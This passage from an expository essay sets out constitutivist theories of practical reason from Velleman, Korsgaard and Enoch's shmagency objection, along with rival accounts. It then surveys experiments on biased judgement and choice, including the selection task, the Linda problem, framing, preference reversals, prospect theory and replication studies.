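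Constitutivists derive norms from aims using a principle that Katsafanas calls Success. According to this principle, if you aim at something, your aim sets a standard for your action and gives you reasons to do what promotes it. A chess player who could bring checkmate nearer by moving her rook has a reason to move it. She no longer has that reason if she gives up the game. But if action itself had a constitutive aim, the resulting reasons would apply to everyone who acts, whatever else they wanted.

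Some philosophers reject Success. They deny, for example, that a terrorist's aim of killing civilians gives him any reason to build a bomb. On their view, rationality requires only that he either take the means to his aim or give up the aim. This requirement would support constitutivism nearly as well, because nobody could give up the aim of action and still act. Showing that action has such an aim is harder, since walking to the shops, robbing a bank and deciding to take a nap don't obviously share one.

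### Velleman: action as self-understanding

David Velleman starts from an observation of Anscombe's. Someone who is walking to her office on purpose knows where she is going, and she doesn't have to watch her feet to find out. Katsafanas reconstructs the rest of the argument roughly like this:

1. When someone acts intentionally, she knows what she is doing without having to observe herself.
2. The best explanation is that she wants to know what she is doing, and satisfies this desire by forming expectations about what she will do and then acting so that they come true.
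3. This desire therefore helps to cause every action, and its role is part of what makes something an action.
4. So action has the constitutive aim of self-understanding.
5. By Success, everyone who acts has a reason to do what she would understand herself doing.

The second step is unusual. Suppose a woman goes to the kitchen wanting coffee. She will understand what she is doing if she pours herself a cup, but not if she pours the pot down the sink. Her desire to understand herself therefore gives her a motive to pour the cup. Once she expects to drink coffee, she has an extra motive to drink it, so such expectations tend to be self-fulfilling.

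Velleman also reaches the same desire by another route, one that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* traces to a debate about free will. People sometimes disown what they do, as when a man blames alcohol for what he said. Harry Frankfurt suggested that a desire is fully a person's own if the person also wants to be moved by it. But the person could disown this second desire too, and so on without end. Velleman stops the regress with the desire to act for reasons, which no agent can disown, since anyone who got rid of it would no longer be an agent. He then explains acting for reasons as doing what makes sense to oneself.

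Many readers doubt that everyone wants to understand themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions people who have made compromises they would rather not think about, and who seem to prefer not to understand what they are doing as they do it. The gym members also pose a difficulty for Velleman, because they went much less often than they had expected to. He could answer that what a member expects to do next month has little influence on what she does on a particular evening, and that if she stays at home, she still knows she is doing so.

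That answer protects the claim that every action involves some self-knowledge. But Velleman also holds that the better reason for an action is the one that would help the agent understand the action better, and Katsafanas objects that this doesn't follow. I can want to know about the Second World War and be satisfied with a popular history. Similarly, a person can want to know what she is doing without wanting to understand herself in any depth.

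Even if the argument succeeds, it supports morality only partly, because a cruel man may understand himself perfectly well when he is being cruel. Velleman says the norms he derives "favor morality without requiring or guaranteeing it".

### Korsgaard: action as self-constitution

Christine Korsgaard argues for the stronger conclusion that an agent is committed to morality simply because she acts. Her argument starts from the difference between what a person does and what merely happens in her. *Self-constitution in the ethics of Plato and Kant* (Korsgaard, 2008) contrasts two models of the mind. In Hume's "Combat Model", reason and passion are independent forces struggling for control. In the "Constitutional Model", which she finds in Plato and Kant, they have different jobs, like the parts of a government. If an action were just the result of whichever force won, it would be hard to say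 why it belonged to the person rather than to the force. On the constitutional model, an action is hers because it comes from the procedures that make her a single agent.

Suppose she wants to go for a walk and also wants to carry on working. Because she can step back from both desires, she needs some principle for choosing between them, even if it is only "do whatever I want most". Korsgaard argues that the principle she chooses by determines how unified she is. In Katsafanas's outline, the argument then runs:

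1. Something is an action only if we can attribute it to the agent as a unified whole.
2. We can do this only if the principle she acts on unifies her.
3. Kant's categorical imperative is the only principle that fully unifies an agent.
4. So the categorical imperative is the constitutive principle of action.

The version of the categorical imperative Korsgaard uses requires us to act only on principles that we could will as universal laws. She gives the same status to Kant's hypothetical imperative, which requires us to take the means to our ends. *How We Can Be Free* (2025) defends giving them the same status. Kant wondered how the categorical imperative could motivate us but didn't wonder this about the hypothetical one, and the paper argues that he was wrong to treat them differently, since both come from the nature of action.

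Korsgaard calls this self-constitution because a person makes herself into one agent by choosing in this way. She doesn't need Success, since the norm is already part of what an action is. A chair that nobody can sit on is a defective chair, and we don't need a further reason to call it one. Korsgaard thinks an action that fails to unify its agent is defective in the same sense.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the need for unity with a colony of small aliens who are impersonating somebody's husband. If one whispers "left" and another "right", the false husband staggers and his wife notices. To pass for one man, they must adopt a general rule for coordinating their movements, and by following it they become a single agent.

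This makes it plausible that an agent needs general principles, but not that those principles must be moral. The aliens' rule unifies them very well, and its purpose is to deceive the man's wife. A principle can be general because I follow it whenever the same situation arises, or because everybody could follow it. Unity within one person seems to require at most the first kind of generality, while Kant's test requires the second. It's also unclear that an agent needs so much unity. A government can set the rules for competition and leave many decisions to competing firms, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a person might manage her desires in a similarly loose way.

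### Can there be bad actions?

If following the categorical imperative is what makes something an action, then a theft isn't an action. We couldn't blame the thief, because he wouldn't have done anything. Velleman faces the same difficulty if only behaviour the agent understands counts as action.

Constitutivists answer by distinguishing between having an aim and achieving it. A chess player doesn't have to win to be playing chess. Similarly, an agent might have to try to understand or unify herself but not have to succeed. Korsgaard adds that success comes in degrees, because an action "can unify and constitute its agent to a greater or lesser degree". A chair with a loose leg is still a chair because we can sit on it, but it is a bad chair because we can't sit on it safely. In the same way, a wrong action unifies its agent enough to count as hers, but less than a right one would.

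This solves the logical problem, but it also implies that people who act wrongly are less unified than people who act well. Consider a woman who has spent ten years selling pensioners shares in a company that doesn't exist. She plans months ahead, keeps careful records, turns down easy profits that might expose her and feels no remorse. Her neighbour is kind but scatterbrained, and he often forgets his promises to drive people to hospital. If actions are better the more they unify the agent, her frauds seem to be better actions than many of his favours.

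Korsgaard could reply that the woman's principle fails Kant's test. If everyone sold worthless shares, nobody would buy any, and the fraud would stop working. That is a good reason to call her principle wrong, but the conflict is between her policy and everyone else adopting it, and she may feel none herself. Korsgaard could also say that the woman's unity is "contingent and unstable", because she might lose it if, for example, she became fond of one of her victims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the argument for this too opaque to reconstruct without controversy. Grief or torture can also destroy an honest person's unity, and the fraudster may be lucky enough never to meet the circumstances that would destroy hers.

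Treating action as a matter of degree also creates a problem for blame. If wrong actions are less unified, and unity is why we attribute actions to people, then the worse the crime, the less it belongs to the criminal. We usually think the opposite about a carefully planned crime. *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls* (Rose-Barry 2017) argues that Korsgaard's theory can't adequately account for evil, and the fraudster example suggests why.

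Candace Vogler's account of action fits the fraudster much better. Vogler also begins with the structure of action, but she finds only steps towards an end. Someone chops nuts because she is making a salad, and it would be irrational to keep chopping after the salad is finished. Since lying and exploiting people can be steps towards an end, Vogler concludes that a person can be thoroughly vicious without being irrational.

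Allowing for degrees also leaves a gap in the constitutivist's argument. Katsafanas argues that even if an agent must be unified to some extent to act at all, it doesn't follow that she is committed to being as unified as possible. The fraudster, for example, is unified enough to carry out her fraud. Katsafanas considers this gap a severe problem for both Korsgaard and Velleman.

### Why be an agent?

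David Enoch argued in 2006 that constitutivism would fail even if every action did have a constitutive aim. If the building is about to collapse, a chess player should stop playing and leave, whatever the best move on the board is. The norms of chess matter to her only if she has a reason to play. Enoch thinks the norms of agency likewise matter only to someone who has a reason to be an agent. He imagines a sceptic who would be happy to be a "shmagent", a being very much like an agent but without the supposed constitutive aim. Constitutivists derive all reasons for action from agency, so they seem unable to give the sceptic a reason to become an agent.

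Some constitutivists reply that agency is inescapable. We can give up chess, but choosing not to act is itself an action. In *The Shmagency Question*, Silverstein (2015) defends constitutivism but rejects this reply, because people escape agency whenever they fall asleep. He compares the claim to calling his office inescapable because he can't leave without first doing something in it.

Silverstein relies instead on Velleman's distinction between two people who might ask the sceptic's question. One is already an agent and wonders whether to remain one. A patient choosing between a general and a local anaesthetic asks this, as does a soldier who thinks of throwing himself on a grenade. These questions make sense, but Silverstein thinks the norms of agency can answer them. If action aimed at pleasure, for instance, an exhausted person might well be right, by that norm, to sleep. The norm would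 still have authority over her, because its authority depends on her being an agent now, not on agency being good.

The other person isn't an agent and wonders whether to become one. Silverstein argues that this question makes no sense, because only a being that can act for reasons can have reasons to act. Likewise, nobody wakes up for a reason. Enoch might say that shmagents have reasons for "shmaction", but we could just as easily say that rocks perform "ractions", which wouldn't show that rocks have reasons to do anything.

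This is convincing if shmagents can't reason. Silverstein thinks he can assume this because Enoch offered to accept the constitutivists' theories of action for the sake of argument, and on those theories a being can act for reasons only because of its constitutive aim or principle. But nobody has to accept those theories. The fraudster deliberates and carries out long plans without any sign of following the categorical imperative. If Korsgaard said that the fraudster was therefore not fully an agent, the fraudster could ask why she should become one, and we would understand the question. Katsafanas concludes that Enoch's objection succeeds if and only if someone can act intentionally without meeting the constitutivist's account of action.

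*Rationality, Shmationality* (Leffler, 2024) extends Enoch's objection to the norms of coherence too. These might seem safer than the norms of morality, because it is hard to imagine an agent who pays no attention to means and ends. For example, you are irrational if you intend to take a train and believe that you must intend to buy a ticket to take it, but don't intend to buy one. Some constitutivists explain the norm you have broken by saying that a disposition to take the necessary means is part of what an intention is.

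Leffler imagines Martians who have no intentions of this kind. Pairs of beliefs and desires directly cause the Martians' movements, but the Martians are still intelligent. They deliberate about what to do and prefer some things to others. A Martian who wanted something and ignored the obvious way of getting it would seem as irrational as a human who did the same. If the norm comes from the nature of intention, the constitutivist can't explain why it applies to the Martian.

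Other constitutivists say that we should be coherent agents because such agency is valuable, for example because plans help us coordinate with other people. Leffler replies by imagining a being that takes the means to its ends except at 2 a.m. on Tuesdays. Its way of life has nearly all the advantages of ours. Its constitution would even be better than ours if a burglar broke in at that hour and threatened to kill its family unless it was incoherent. So the value of agency doesn't explain why we should follow the usual norm of taking the means to our ends rather than one with exceptions.

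The first case depends on whether one explanation has to cover every possible thinker. Leffler argues that separate accounts for humans and Martians would be untidy and ad hoc, but he grants that a constitutivist could give up universality and explain only why the norms bind the great majority of humans. The Tuesday case also shows that Davidson's argument gives constitutivists little support. A being that is incoherent for a moment each week is easy to interpret, so it satisfies any reasonable minimum for having beliefs and aims, but the argument doesn't establish whether it has a reason to be coherent at that moment.

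### Accounts of action without such a norm

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Frankfurt defined action as movement that an agent guides. A driver coasting downhill may not touch the pedals or the wheel for a while, but he is still driving, because he is ready to correct the car if it strays. A spider walking across the floor also guides its legs. If a boy ties strings to the legs and pulls them, they may move in the same pattern, but the spider isn't walking. Frankfurt also distinguished guidance by the agent from guidance by a mechanism inside the agent. Someone's pupils widen when the light fades, and this serves a purpose, but she doesn't widen them.

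Frankfurt's definition makes action far more common than Korsgaard's or Velleman's does, because it includes what a spider does, and a spider has no principles and presumably doesn't care whether it understands itself. Silverstein reports their likely answer, that squirrels do all sorts of things but none of them for a reason. They could add that Frankfurt hasn't explained what it is for the whole spider, rather than some part of it, to guide the legs, which is the question Korsgaard tried to answer about people. That is fair, but the answer must also apply to spiders, so it would be odd if it had to include a moral principle.

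Michael Stocker and Kieran Setiya denied that people who act for reasons must see anything good in what they do. In *Desiring the Bad* (1979), Stocker argued that what we value can differ from what motivates us. Someone exhausted or in despair may see as clearly as ever that he could help a friend and that doing so would be good, yet have no wish to do it. People can also want to do something precisely because it would harm someone.

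Setiya argued in *Reasons without Rationalism* (2007) that to act for a reason, a person needs only a certain kind of belief about why she is acting, and that this belief must help to move her. She doesn't have to think the reason is a good one. A man's reason for refusing to go to his brother's wedding might be an insult from ten years earlier, even if he admits that the insult doesn't justify staying away. Like Velleman, Setiya takes seriously the idea that we know what we are doing when we act, but he thinks the nature of action involves too little to provide standards for acting well.

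Velleman can accept most of this, because an action can make sense to someone without seeming good to her. Staying in bed may be what a man in despair would expect of himself, and sulking may be in character for the brother. Korsgaard can say that both men act on some principle, though a poor one. But the more readily constitutivists accommodate such people, the less their theories require of an agent. As Katsafanas describes their choice, building more into the definition of action makes it easier to derive norms from it but makes the result less interesting.

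### Millgram's bounded agents

Elijah Millgram doubts that we should describe a perfect agent at all. Philosophers such as Korsgaard and Velleman usually ask what it would take to be fully an agent and treat ordinary people as falling short of that. In *Bounded Agency*, Millgram (2019) proposes studying real agents in their own terms, as some researchers study the rules of thumb people reason with.

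Millgram begins with an agent's ability to stay on course. If I kick a ball across a car park towards my car, a gust of wind may blow it aside or children may pick it up. If I walk there myself, I will lean into the wind, go round the children and probably arrive. Millgram calls this ability determination, and it includes staying on course when there are reasons to leave it. A friend of his has decided to keep some time free of work, although every item on her endless list of tasks comes with a convincing reason to do it now. She is an agent partly because she can keep to her decision despite those reasons.

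The traits that keep an agent on course depend on its environment. An incorruptible official does well in an honest institution, but gets nothing done in one where everybody works by exchanging favours. Good health helps the hero of an adventure film, but during mass conscription the sickly are the ones who can carry on with their plans. The same is true of ways of deciding what to do. A person who acts only on fixed goals is lost when those goals become irrelevant, like a social climber after a revolution has abolished the aristocracy. Someone who makes plans and sticks to them does well in an orderly society, but not if she is so poor that every small unexpected expense upsets her plans. Someone who does more of whatever makes her feel good and less of whatever makes her feel bad can find new goals when the old ones fail, but she is vulnerable to heroin, which acts directly on the feelings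 that guide her.

Millgram argues that we can't rescue the ideal by imagining an agent who changes her way of deciding whenever her surroundings change. He compares her to the hero of Woody Allen's film *Zelig*, who fits in wherever he goes. In a hostile society, Zelig would conform out of fear, but in a newly founded kibbutz he would have to conform out of enthusiasm for its ideals. Millgram asks what would make this one mission rather than two, since the motive that sustained it in the hostile society is gone in the kibbutz. People do sometimes manage such changes, as when a researcher becomes a dean, but we have no general account of how a mission could survive every possible change of this kind. He therefore concludes that we have no coherent idea of an agent who would keep to her mission in every environment. He recommends studying one kind of agent at a time, in the environments that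 suit it, as botanists and zoologists used to study plants and animals.

This conflicts with Korsgaard's view that moral principles should "hold us together in any environment, any circumstance, come what may". If Millgram is right, nothing could do that. His argument is better evidence that we don't understand the ideal agent than that such an agent is impossible, but a standard nobody understands is still of little use for judging real people.

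Velleman can reply more easily, because he can compare actions without describing a perfect agent. We can say that one action makes more sense to a person than another, just as we can say that one bridge is stronger than another without having any idea of a bridge that would hold under every load.

A constitutivist could also point out that Millgram's own account includes a standard. If agents are things that stay on course, then someone who gives up a mission at the first difficulty has done worse as an agent than someone who carries on. This supports what Katsafanas calls the least ambitious kind of constitutivism, on which action commits us only to taking the known and available means to our ends. That norm is hard to reject, since someone who never took any steps towards an end would hardly be pursuing it. But it doesn't favour planners over people who follow their feelings, and the fraudster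 satisfies it too, so anyone who wants to condemn her will need a norm from another source.

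## What have experiments shown about systematic departures from rational choice?

Psychologists who study errors of judgement and choice take a rule from logic, probability theory or decision theory, usually without asking where such norms come from. They set people a problem to which the rule gives a definite answer and count how many get it right. Wrong answers alone don't show a bias, because careless or confused people give them too. A bias leads most people to make the same mistake, which psychologists can predict, whereas careless mistakes go in all directions.

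### Testing a rule and judging probabilities

The card experiment that Stich used against Dennett was the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason invented in the 1960s. It tests whether people know what would show a rule to be false. In the version Stich describes, subjects see four cards, each with its left or right half masked. The visible halves show a circle on the left, no circle on the left, a circle on the right, and no circle on the right. The rule is that any card with a circle on the left also has one on the right. Subjects must name the cards they need to unmask to find out whether the rule holds for all four.

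A card can only break the rule by having a circle on the left and none on the right, so the right answer is to unmask the card that shows a circle on the left and the card that shows no circle on the right. In one group of 128 university students, five gave this answer. The most common mistakes were to choose both cards with a visible circle, or only the one with a circle on the left. Unmasking the card with a circle on the right is pointless, since it fits the rule whatever is on its left.

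Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird asked some of the people who had chosen only one card to also unmask the card they had missed. These participants found a circle on its left, which broke the rule. Many agreed that the rule was false but still insisted that they hadn't needed to see that card.

Success depends heavily on what the rule is about. People did just as badly when the rule was that envelopes with a vowel on one side have an even number on the other. But 22 of 24 people got it right in an experiment where the rule was that sealed envelopes carry a five-penny stamp. The problems have the same logical form, so people who fail with circles and vowels can't simply lack the ability to look for counterexamples.

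The best-known error about probability concerns an imaginary woman called Linda. She is 31, single, clever and outspoken, and as a philosophy student she worried about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear protests. In the early 1980s, Tversky and Kahneman asked students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. According to *Irrationality in humans and creativity in AI*, 82% still made the error when they rated each statement from 1 to 9 instead. The average rating was 3.5 for "bank teller" and 5.6 for the feminist bank teller.

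These answers violate the conjunction rule, which follows from the way probabilities multiply:

P(teller and feminist) = P(teller) × P(feminist, if she is a teller)

The last term can't be greater than 1, so the combination can't be more probable than "bank teller" alone. If Linda has a 5% chance of being a bank teller, and a 90% chance of being a feminist given that she is a bank teller, the combination has a probability of 4.5%. As *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* points out, her description makes no difference to the right answer.

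Tversky and Kahneman thought that people judge probability by resemblance, a heuristic they called representativeness. Linda sounds like a feminist and not much like a bank teller, so a feminist bank teller sounds more like her than a bank teller does. The average rankings of probability and resemblance had a correlation of 0.98. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* reports this figure but disputes that most people who rank "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller" have made an error.

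People who see both options may take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who isn't a feminist", which would excuse their answers. Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments makes this less plausible. One group judged how likely the people in some short profiles were to be lawyers, or to be Republicans, while a different group judged how likely they were to be Republican lawyers, so nobody could contrast the simple description with the combined one. Yet when a profile suggested a Republican who probably wasn't a lawyer, the second group still rated him more likely to be a Republican lawyer than the first group rated him to be a lawyer. A limitation of this design is that the inconsistency was between groups, so no single person contradicted himself.

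Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein found that people make a similar mistake about chains of events, judging a sequence to be more probable than the least likely event in it. This mistake could matter when judging the safety of a nuclear reactor, where a disaster may require several things to go wrong in turn.

Irrelevant numbers can influence people's estimates, an effect known as anchoring. In a 1974 demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune that they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65. This violates the norm that only evidence should change an estimate, because the spin of a wheel isn't evidence about the United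 Nations.

Information can also influence people after they learn that it was false. In an experiment that Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and their colleagues published in 1975, people tried to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones. The experimenters told each person that they were doing much better than average, about average or much worse, regardless of their answers. Afterwards the experimenters admitted that the scores were unrelated to the answers, and showed each person the instruction sheet that had set their score in advance. People who had been told they were doing well still rated their ability higher than the average group did, and people who had been told they were doing badly rated theirs lower.

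### Describing the same choice differently

Coherent preferences shouldn't depend on how somebody describes the options. To test this, Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that an unusual Asian disease was about to reach the United States, where it was expected to kill 600 people. They gave 152 students these options:

- Programme A: 200 people will be saved.
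- Programme B: there is a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody.

Another 155 students read the same story with these options:

- Programme C: 400 people will die.
- Programme D: there is a 1/3 chance that nobody will die and a 2/3 chance that all 600 will.

Programme C is the same as A, and D is the same as B. But 72% of the students in one group chose A, while only 22% in the other chose C. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently had they read the other description. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university teachers and doctors.

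Framing can even lead people to choose an option that is plainly worse. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 students two decisions at the same time. In one, 84% preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of $1,000. In the other, 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Overall, 73% chose both of these options, which together amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which amounts to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. That pair leaves people $10 better off whether they win or lose, so anyone who prefers more money to less should take it. When Tversky and Kahneman offered the two combined gambles directly to 86 other people, all of them chose the better one. People made much the same mistake in a version of the original problem with real money.

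### Choosing one bet and paying more for the other

How an experimenter asks about a preference shouldn't affect the answer either. If someone would rather have one bet than another, she should also put a higher price on it. In 1971, Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that people often don't. They used pairs in which one bet gave a high chance of a modest win and the other a lower chance of a bigger win. Here is a pair of this kind from later experiments:

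- Safer bet: a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1.
- Riskier bet: an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50.

When two bets both pay about $3.85 on average, many people choose the safer one but ask for more money to give up the riskier one. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 people asked for more for the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one.

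Suppose a woman prices the riskier bet at $6 and the safer one at $3.80 but would choose the safer one over the riskier one. If those prices are what the bets are worth to her, somebody can sell her the riskier bet for $6, let her swap it for the safer one, and buy that back for $3.80. She ends up with neither bet and $2.20 less than she started with, like the agent in the money pump.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the psychologists' experiments had been careless. In 1979 they listed thirteen possible explanations, such as that the subjects had no reason to think hard or didn't understand what a selling price was, and designed experiments to rule most of them out. Some of their subjects played for real money. To encourage honest prices, the experimenters drew a random offer after each subject named a price, and bought the bet only if the offer was at least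 that high. A subject who asked for too much could therefore miss a good sale, and one who asked for too little could be forced into a bad one. Reversals persisted. Among people who had chosen the safer bet, the rate was 56% without payment and about 70% with it.

Other economists noticed that this procedure gives people a reason to state their true price only if they satisfy the independence axiom, which many people violate. In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman used a method of payment without this flaw and still found reversals. Most happened because people put too high a price on the riskier bet. This is probably because people who have to name a sum of money concentrate on the sums in the bet, so they give more attention to the $16 prize than to the low chance of winning it.

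### The Allais pattern

Kahneman and Tversky tested Allais's challenge to the independence axiom in their 1979 paper on prospect theory. They put his two choices to 72 people, using hypothetical sums in Israeli pounds. Of these people, 82% preferred a certain 2,400 to the gamble with a 1% chance of nothing, but 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. In expected utility theory, the first preference means that

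u(2,400) > 0.33 × u(2,500) + 0.66 × u(2,400)

Subtracting 0.66 × u(2,400) from both sides leaves 0.34 × u(2,400) > 0.33 × u(2,500), which contradicts the second preference. An ordinary dislike of risk can't explain this contradiction, because the theory already represents it in the utilities.

People also make such choices when they aren't told the probabilities. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) gave 156 money managers two pairs of bets on how much the Dow Jones index would change between that day's close and the next day's.

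| Option | Difference below 30 | From 30 to 35 | Above 35 | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, safer | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 68% |
| Pair 1, riskier | $25,000 | $0 | $75,000 | 32% |
| Pair 2, safer | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 23% |
| Pair 2, riskier | $0 | $0 | $75,000 | 77% |

Within each pair, both options pay the same if the difference is below 30, so that case gives no reason to prefer either. The two pairs are identical in all other cases, so independence requires a manager to choose the safer option both times or the riskier option both times. Instead, 53% chose the safer option from pair 1 and the riskier one from pair 2. The totals imply that only about 8% did the reverse, which is hard to explain if the inconsistencies were just slips. In a similar experiment, 98 Stanford students bet on a football match, with real payment for one in ten, and 46% made the same pair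 of choices.

People seem especially attracted to certainty. In the 1981 article, 78% of people preferred a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45, but only 42% preferred a 25% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $45. The second choice is the first with every probability divided by four. Another group was offered a two-stage game. They had a 75% chance of being eliminated with nothing in the first stage. If they reached the second, they would receive either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, but they had to choose between these before the game began. Their overall chances were therefore the same as in the second choice, 25% for $30 or 20% for $45, but 74% chose the "sure" $30, as if they had already reached the second stage.

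### Prospect theory

Prospect theory keeps the basic form of expected utility but changes both the values and the weights. People value gains and losses relative to a reference point, often what they have now, rather than valuing their total wealth. They also replace each probability with a decision weight. Before doing either, they settle on a way of seeing the problem, called a frame. Tversky and Kahneman admitted in 1992 that they had no formal theory of how people do this.

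Their 1992 formulas for value are

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x

v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of x

The exponent is below 1, so each extra dollar matters a little less than the one before. Going from a gain of $10 to one of $20 makes more difference than going from $110 to $120. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. For the decision weight of a probability p, the formula is

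w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. If γ were 1, the weight would simply equal the probability. With these lower numbers, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and high ones.

These are median estimates from 25 graduate students, each of whom spent three hours choosing between gambles and sure sums. As an example, take a 10% chance of winning $25. The weight of 10% is

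w(0.10) = 0.245 / (0.245 + 0.938)^1.64 ≈ 0.186

so the chance counts for nearly twice as much as it should. The value of $25 is 25^0.88, or about 17.0, and the gamble is worth 0.186 × 17.0, or about 3.17. A sure gain has the same value if it is 3.17^(1/0.88), or about $3.70. The average payout is only $2.50. The formulas for losses imply that the same person would give about $3.34 to get rid of a 10% risk of losing $25. She might therefore buy both lottery tickets and insurance, even though both cost more than they pay out on average.

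The pattern reverses at high probabilities. The table gives the sure sum that the median student in the 1992 experiment found as good, or as bad, as each of four gambles.

| Gamble | Average result | Equivalent sure sum | Attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | +$5 | +$14 | Seeks it |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | +$95 | +$78 | Avoids it |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | Avoids it |
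| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 | Seeks it |

Prospect theory can also account for the Allais pattern. When a gamble has several possible gains, the weight of each one is the weight of the chance of doing at least that well, minus the weight of the chance of doing better. By the formula, raising a probability from 33% to 34% adds only 0.005 to its weight, while raising it from 99% to 100% adds 0.088, or about 17 times as much. People therefore care much more about removing the last 1% chance of nothing than about going from 33% to 34%. With the 1992 numbers, the theory predicts both of the popular choices. The exact figures are only a rough guide, because Tversky and Kahneman claimed a good fit for their formula only between 5% and 95%.

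In the Asian disease problem, the description changes the reference point. If we apply the value formulas to lives and leave the probabilities as they are, saving 200 people has a value of 106, while a one-in-three chance of saving 600 has a value of about 93. When the reference point is that nobody dies, 400 deaths have a value of −439, and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths has a value of about −418. The sure option therefore has the higher value when the question is about saving people, and the gamble does when it is about deaths. But the theory doesn't explain why people accept the reference point in the question instead of working out that the programmes are the same in both versions.

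### Do the results hold up?

One worry about these experiments is that many of the choices were hypothetical or for small sums. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman wrote that all the major violations of expected utility theory, including preference reversals, had appeared both with and without real money. The economist Colin Camerer had found in a study of several hundred people that those who played the gambles gave essentially the same answers as those who didn't. Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata ran experiments in Beijing, where they could afford to let students win about three months' income in a single session. The students still overvalued small chances of winning, but somewhat less than when the prizes were small.

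Another worry is that the original samples were small and that many famous findings in psychology have failed to replicate. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, repeated most of the 1979 experiment with 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. They used 17 of the original 20 questions and converted the sums into current local money. The results replicated for 94% of the questions and for 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions on which Kahneman and Tversky had based their theory.

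However, 77% of the effects were smaller than in 1979, counting each question in each country separately. The least reliable was the reflection effect, in which people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. In one comparison, it appeared in only 16% of countries. That comparison may have been a poor test, because people were evenly divided between the two gambles involving gains, so there was no preference to reverse.

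Prospect theory could account for 91% of the pairs of choices in this study, and expected utility theory for 44%. This comparison overstates prospect theory's advantage, because two questions with two options each allow four patterns of answers and prospect theory permits three of them, so someone answering at random would usually agree with it. The direction of the departures from expected utility theory is more informative, since 47% of the pairs departed in the direction prospect theory predicts and only 9% in the opposite direction.

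The Many Labs project tested a wider range of findings. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein, Ratliff and colleagues reported testing 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples. Ten replicated consistently, including framing, anchoring and the effect of sunk costs, which can't be recovered and so should not affect a decision. People said they were more likely to sit through a football game in freezing weather if they had paid for the ticket than if it had been free. The two clear failures were studies of how a picture of a flag or of money influences political attitudes. Results differed little between online and laboratory participants, or between Americans and others.

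In Klein and colleagues' replication, the Asian disease problem produced an effect about half as large as in 1981. Scientific American's *Dozens of Labs Respond to Call to Bolster Reliability of Psychology Research* described the anchoring effect as substantially more powerful than in the original study, but the procedures differed. The original experimenters asked people whether a quantity, such as the distance from San Francisco to New York, was greater or less than some number, and then asked for an estimate. Klein and colleagues instead told people that the distance was more than 1,500 miles. This is true information about the distance, so part of the larger effect may have been a reasonable response to a hint.

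Anchoring also seems to affect people's preferences less than their factual judgments. In 2014, Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated an experiment in which an arbitrary number had strongly influenced how much money people demanded for listening to an unpleasant noise. They found a much smaller effect.

A larger sequel, *Many labs 2* (2018), was less encouraging for psychology as a whole. It tested 28 findings on 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories, and only 15 (54%) replicated. One that did came from another problem in the 1981 article, in which people are more willing to make a trip to save $5 on a cheap item than on an expensive one. In a study published in 2022, Ruggeri and a larger team asked 13,629 people in 61 countries to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. They found five familiar kinds of inconsistency across the whole sample,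 and people on low incomes were no more prone to them than anyone else.

### How strong is loss aversion?

The simplest evidence for loss aversion comes from bets on a coin toss. In the 1992 experiment, the median student would risk losing $25 only if she could win at least $61. She wanted $101 to risk $50, $202 to risk $100, and $280 to risk $150. These sums suggest that losses count about twice as much as gains. A general dislike of risk can't easily explain such a large gap. When Tversky and Kahneman changed similar gambles so that every outcome was a gain, the students asked for only about a dollar more on one side of the bet to make up for a dollar less on the other.

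Later research has cast doubt on how general this ratio is. In 2015, Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart varied the range of sums in a series of coin-toss bets. People who saw gains of up to $40 and losses of up to $20 appeared loss averse. When the two ranges were equal, loss aversion disappeared, and when losses went up to $40 and gains only to $20, people gave gains more weight than losses. They propose that we judge a sum by comparing it with others we have seen recently, so a $15 loss seems larger than a $15 gain when losses stop at $20 and gains reach $40. If so, an experimenter who offers larger gains than losses, as is common, will find more loss aversion than people would show elsewhere.

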